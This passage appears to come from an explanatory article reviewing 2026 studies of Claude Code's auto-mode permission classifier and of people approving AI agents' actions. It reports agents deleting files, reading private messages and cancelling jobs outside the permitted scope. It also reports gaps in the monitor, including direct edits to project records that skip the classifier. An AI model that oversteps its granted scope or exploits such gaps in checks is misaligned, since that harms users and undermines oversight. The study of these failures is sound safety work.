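The comparison gives no false rejection rate for either side, and the catch rates mean little without one. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment did not test the harder question of what the user had authorized. It is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands out of habit, but weaker evidence about how the classifier handles a plausible action that goes slightly too far.

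People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required. They read plain descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and had no other job, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study had to judge commands while coding.

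Yan's study also shows the limits of sending doubtful actions to a person. In another group, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven excessive ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some of these actions were mild, such as calling the airport, which most participants approved. But a third or more also approved permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

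Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. They may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

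Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This helps only if they read the prompts carefully, and knowing the risks may not be enough to make them do so. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 70% of those who knew of an incident or a worrying practice often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Limiting manual approval to a few serious actions should help, since the testers' catch rate fell as they saw more prompts.

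### Why a stress test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published miss rate for auto mode. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks that required canceling jobs, restarting services, or deleting stored files or branches. The requests made the goal clear but often left the scope or risk unspecified, and an answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change. Of the 142 actions that went outside the key, 115 ran, a miss rate of 81.0%.

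This is much higher than 17% partly because many of the actions never reached the classifier. The test environments kept their records of jobs and stored files inside the project directory, where auto mode allows edits without consulting the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the record directly. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check. A designer who exempts a type of action because it is usually harmless should ask what else the worker could do with it.

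The classifier also did badly on the actions it evaluated. On these tasks, it missed 70.3% of the actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 31.9% of those within it. This gives a J of about −0.02, which means it was no better than chance at separating permitted actions from forbidden ones.

The likely explanation is that the answer key contained rules the classifier had never seen. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents. Of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include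 that limit.

Anthropic's 52 cases were different, because each action had been refused by an employee or flagged afterwards. The classifier usually recognized the danger too, even in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and do not treat their result as contradicting the 17%. It would be wrong to read 81% as the miss rate on everyday coding, or to expect 17% when requests are vague. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

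To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues added to each request one sentence stating the permitted scope, such as whose files the agent could delete. They then resubmitted the same recorded actions to Claude Code's classifier.

| Test of Claude Code | Missed, outside the scope | Blocked, within the scope |
|---|---|---|
| April, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| April, only actions the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
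| November, original requests | 54% | 37% |
| November, same actions resubmitted | 67% | 42% |
| November, resubmitted with the scope stated | 8% | 2% |

The November rates for missed actions rest on only 24 actions, and separate runs with the original requests missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so the table can't show whether the classifier improved after April. When the request stated the scope, misses dropped to two, a larger change than the variation between runs. False rejections also fell, so the classifier did not just become stricter.

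Stating the scope also helped the worker. When Claude Code repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, it proposed no actions outside the permitted scope, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. These results are close to a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key. A real user may forget a restriction or not realize it matters.

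A stronger classifier model produced fewer misses because it refused to answer, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 second-stage requests. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false rejections rose from 23 to 134.

The tests also measured the effect of hiding tool results. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the actions using the same procedure, modeled on the checker in the agent Qwen Code. Without a stated scope, adding tool results did not help; the miss rate was 58% without them and 62% with them. With a stated scope, adding them cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The effect was greatest when the agent canceled a job by its number. With the scope stated, the models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they could not see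 the tool results and 4% when they could.

A rule such as "cancel only my own jobs" is of little use to a verifier that can't find out who owns job abc123. Showing it all the tool results would let in the hostile text that Anthropic wanted to keep out. It may be safer for the surrounding software to look up the owner and pass on only that fact, as Claude Code already does with unsaved changes. Users can build this themselves, because Anthropic provides a field that lets their programs attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read. Neither study tested this approach, so a designer would need to measure whether the extra fact reduces misses as much as the full results did.
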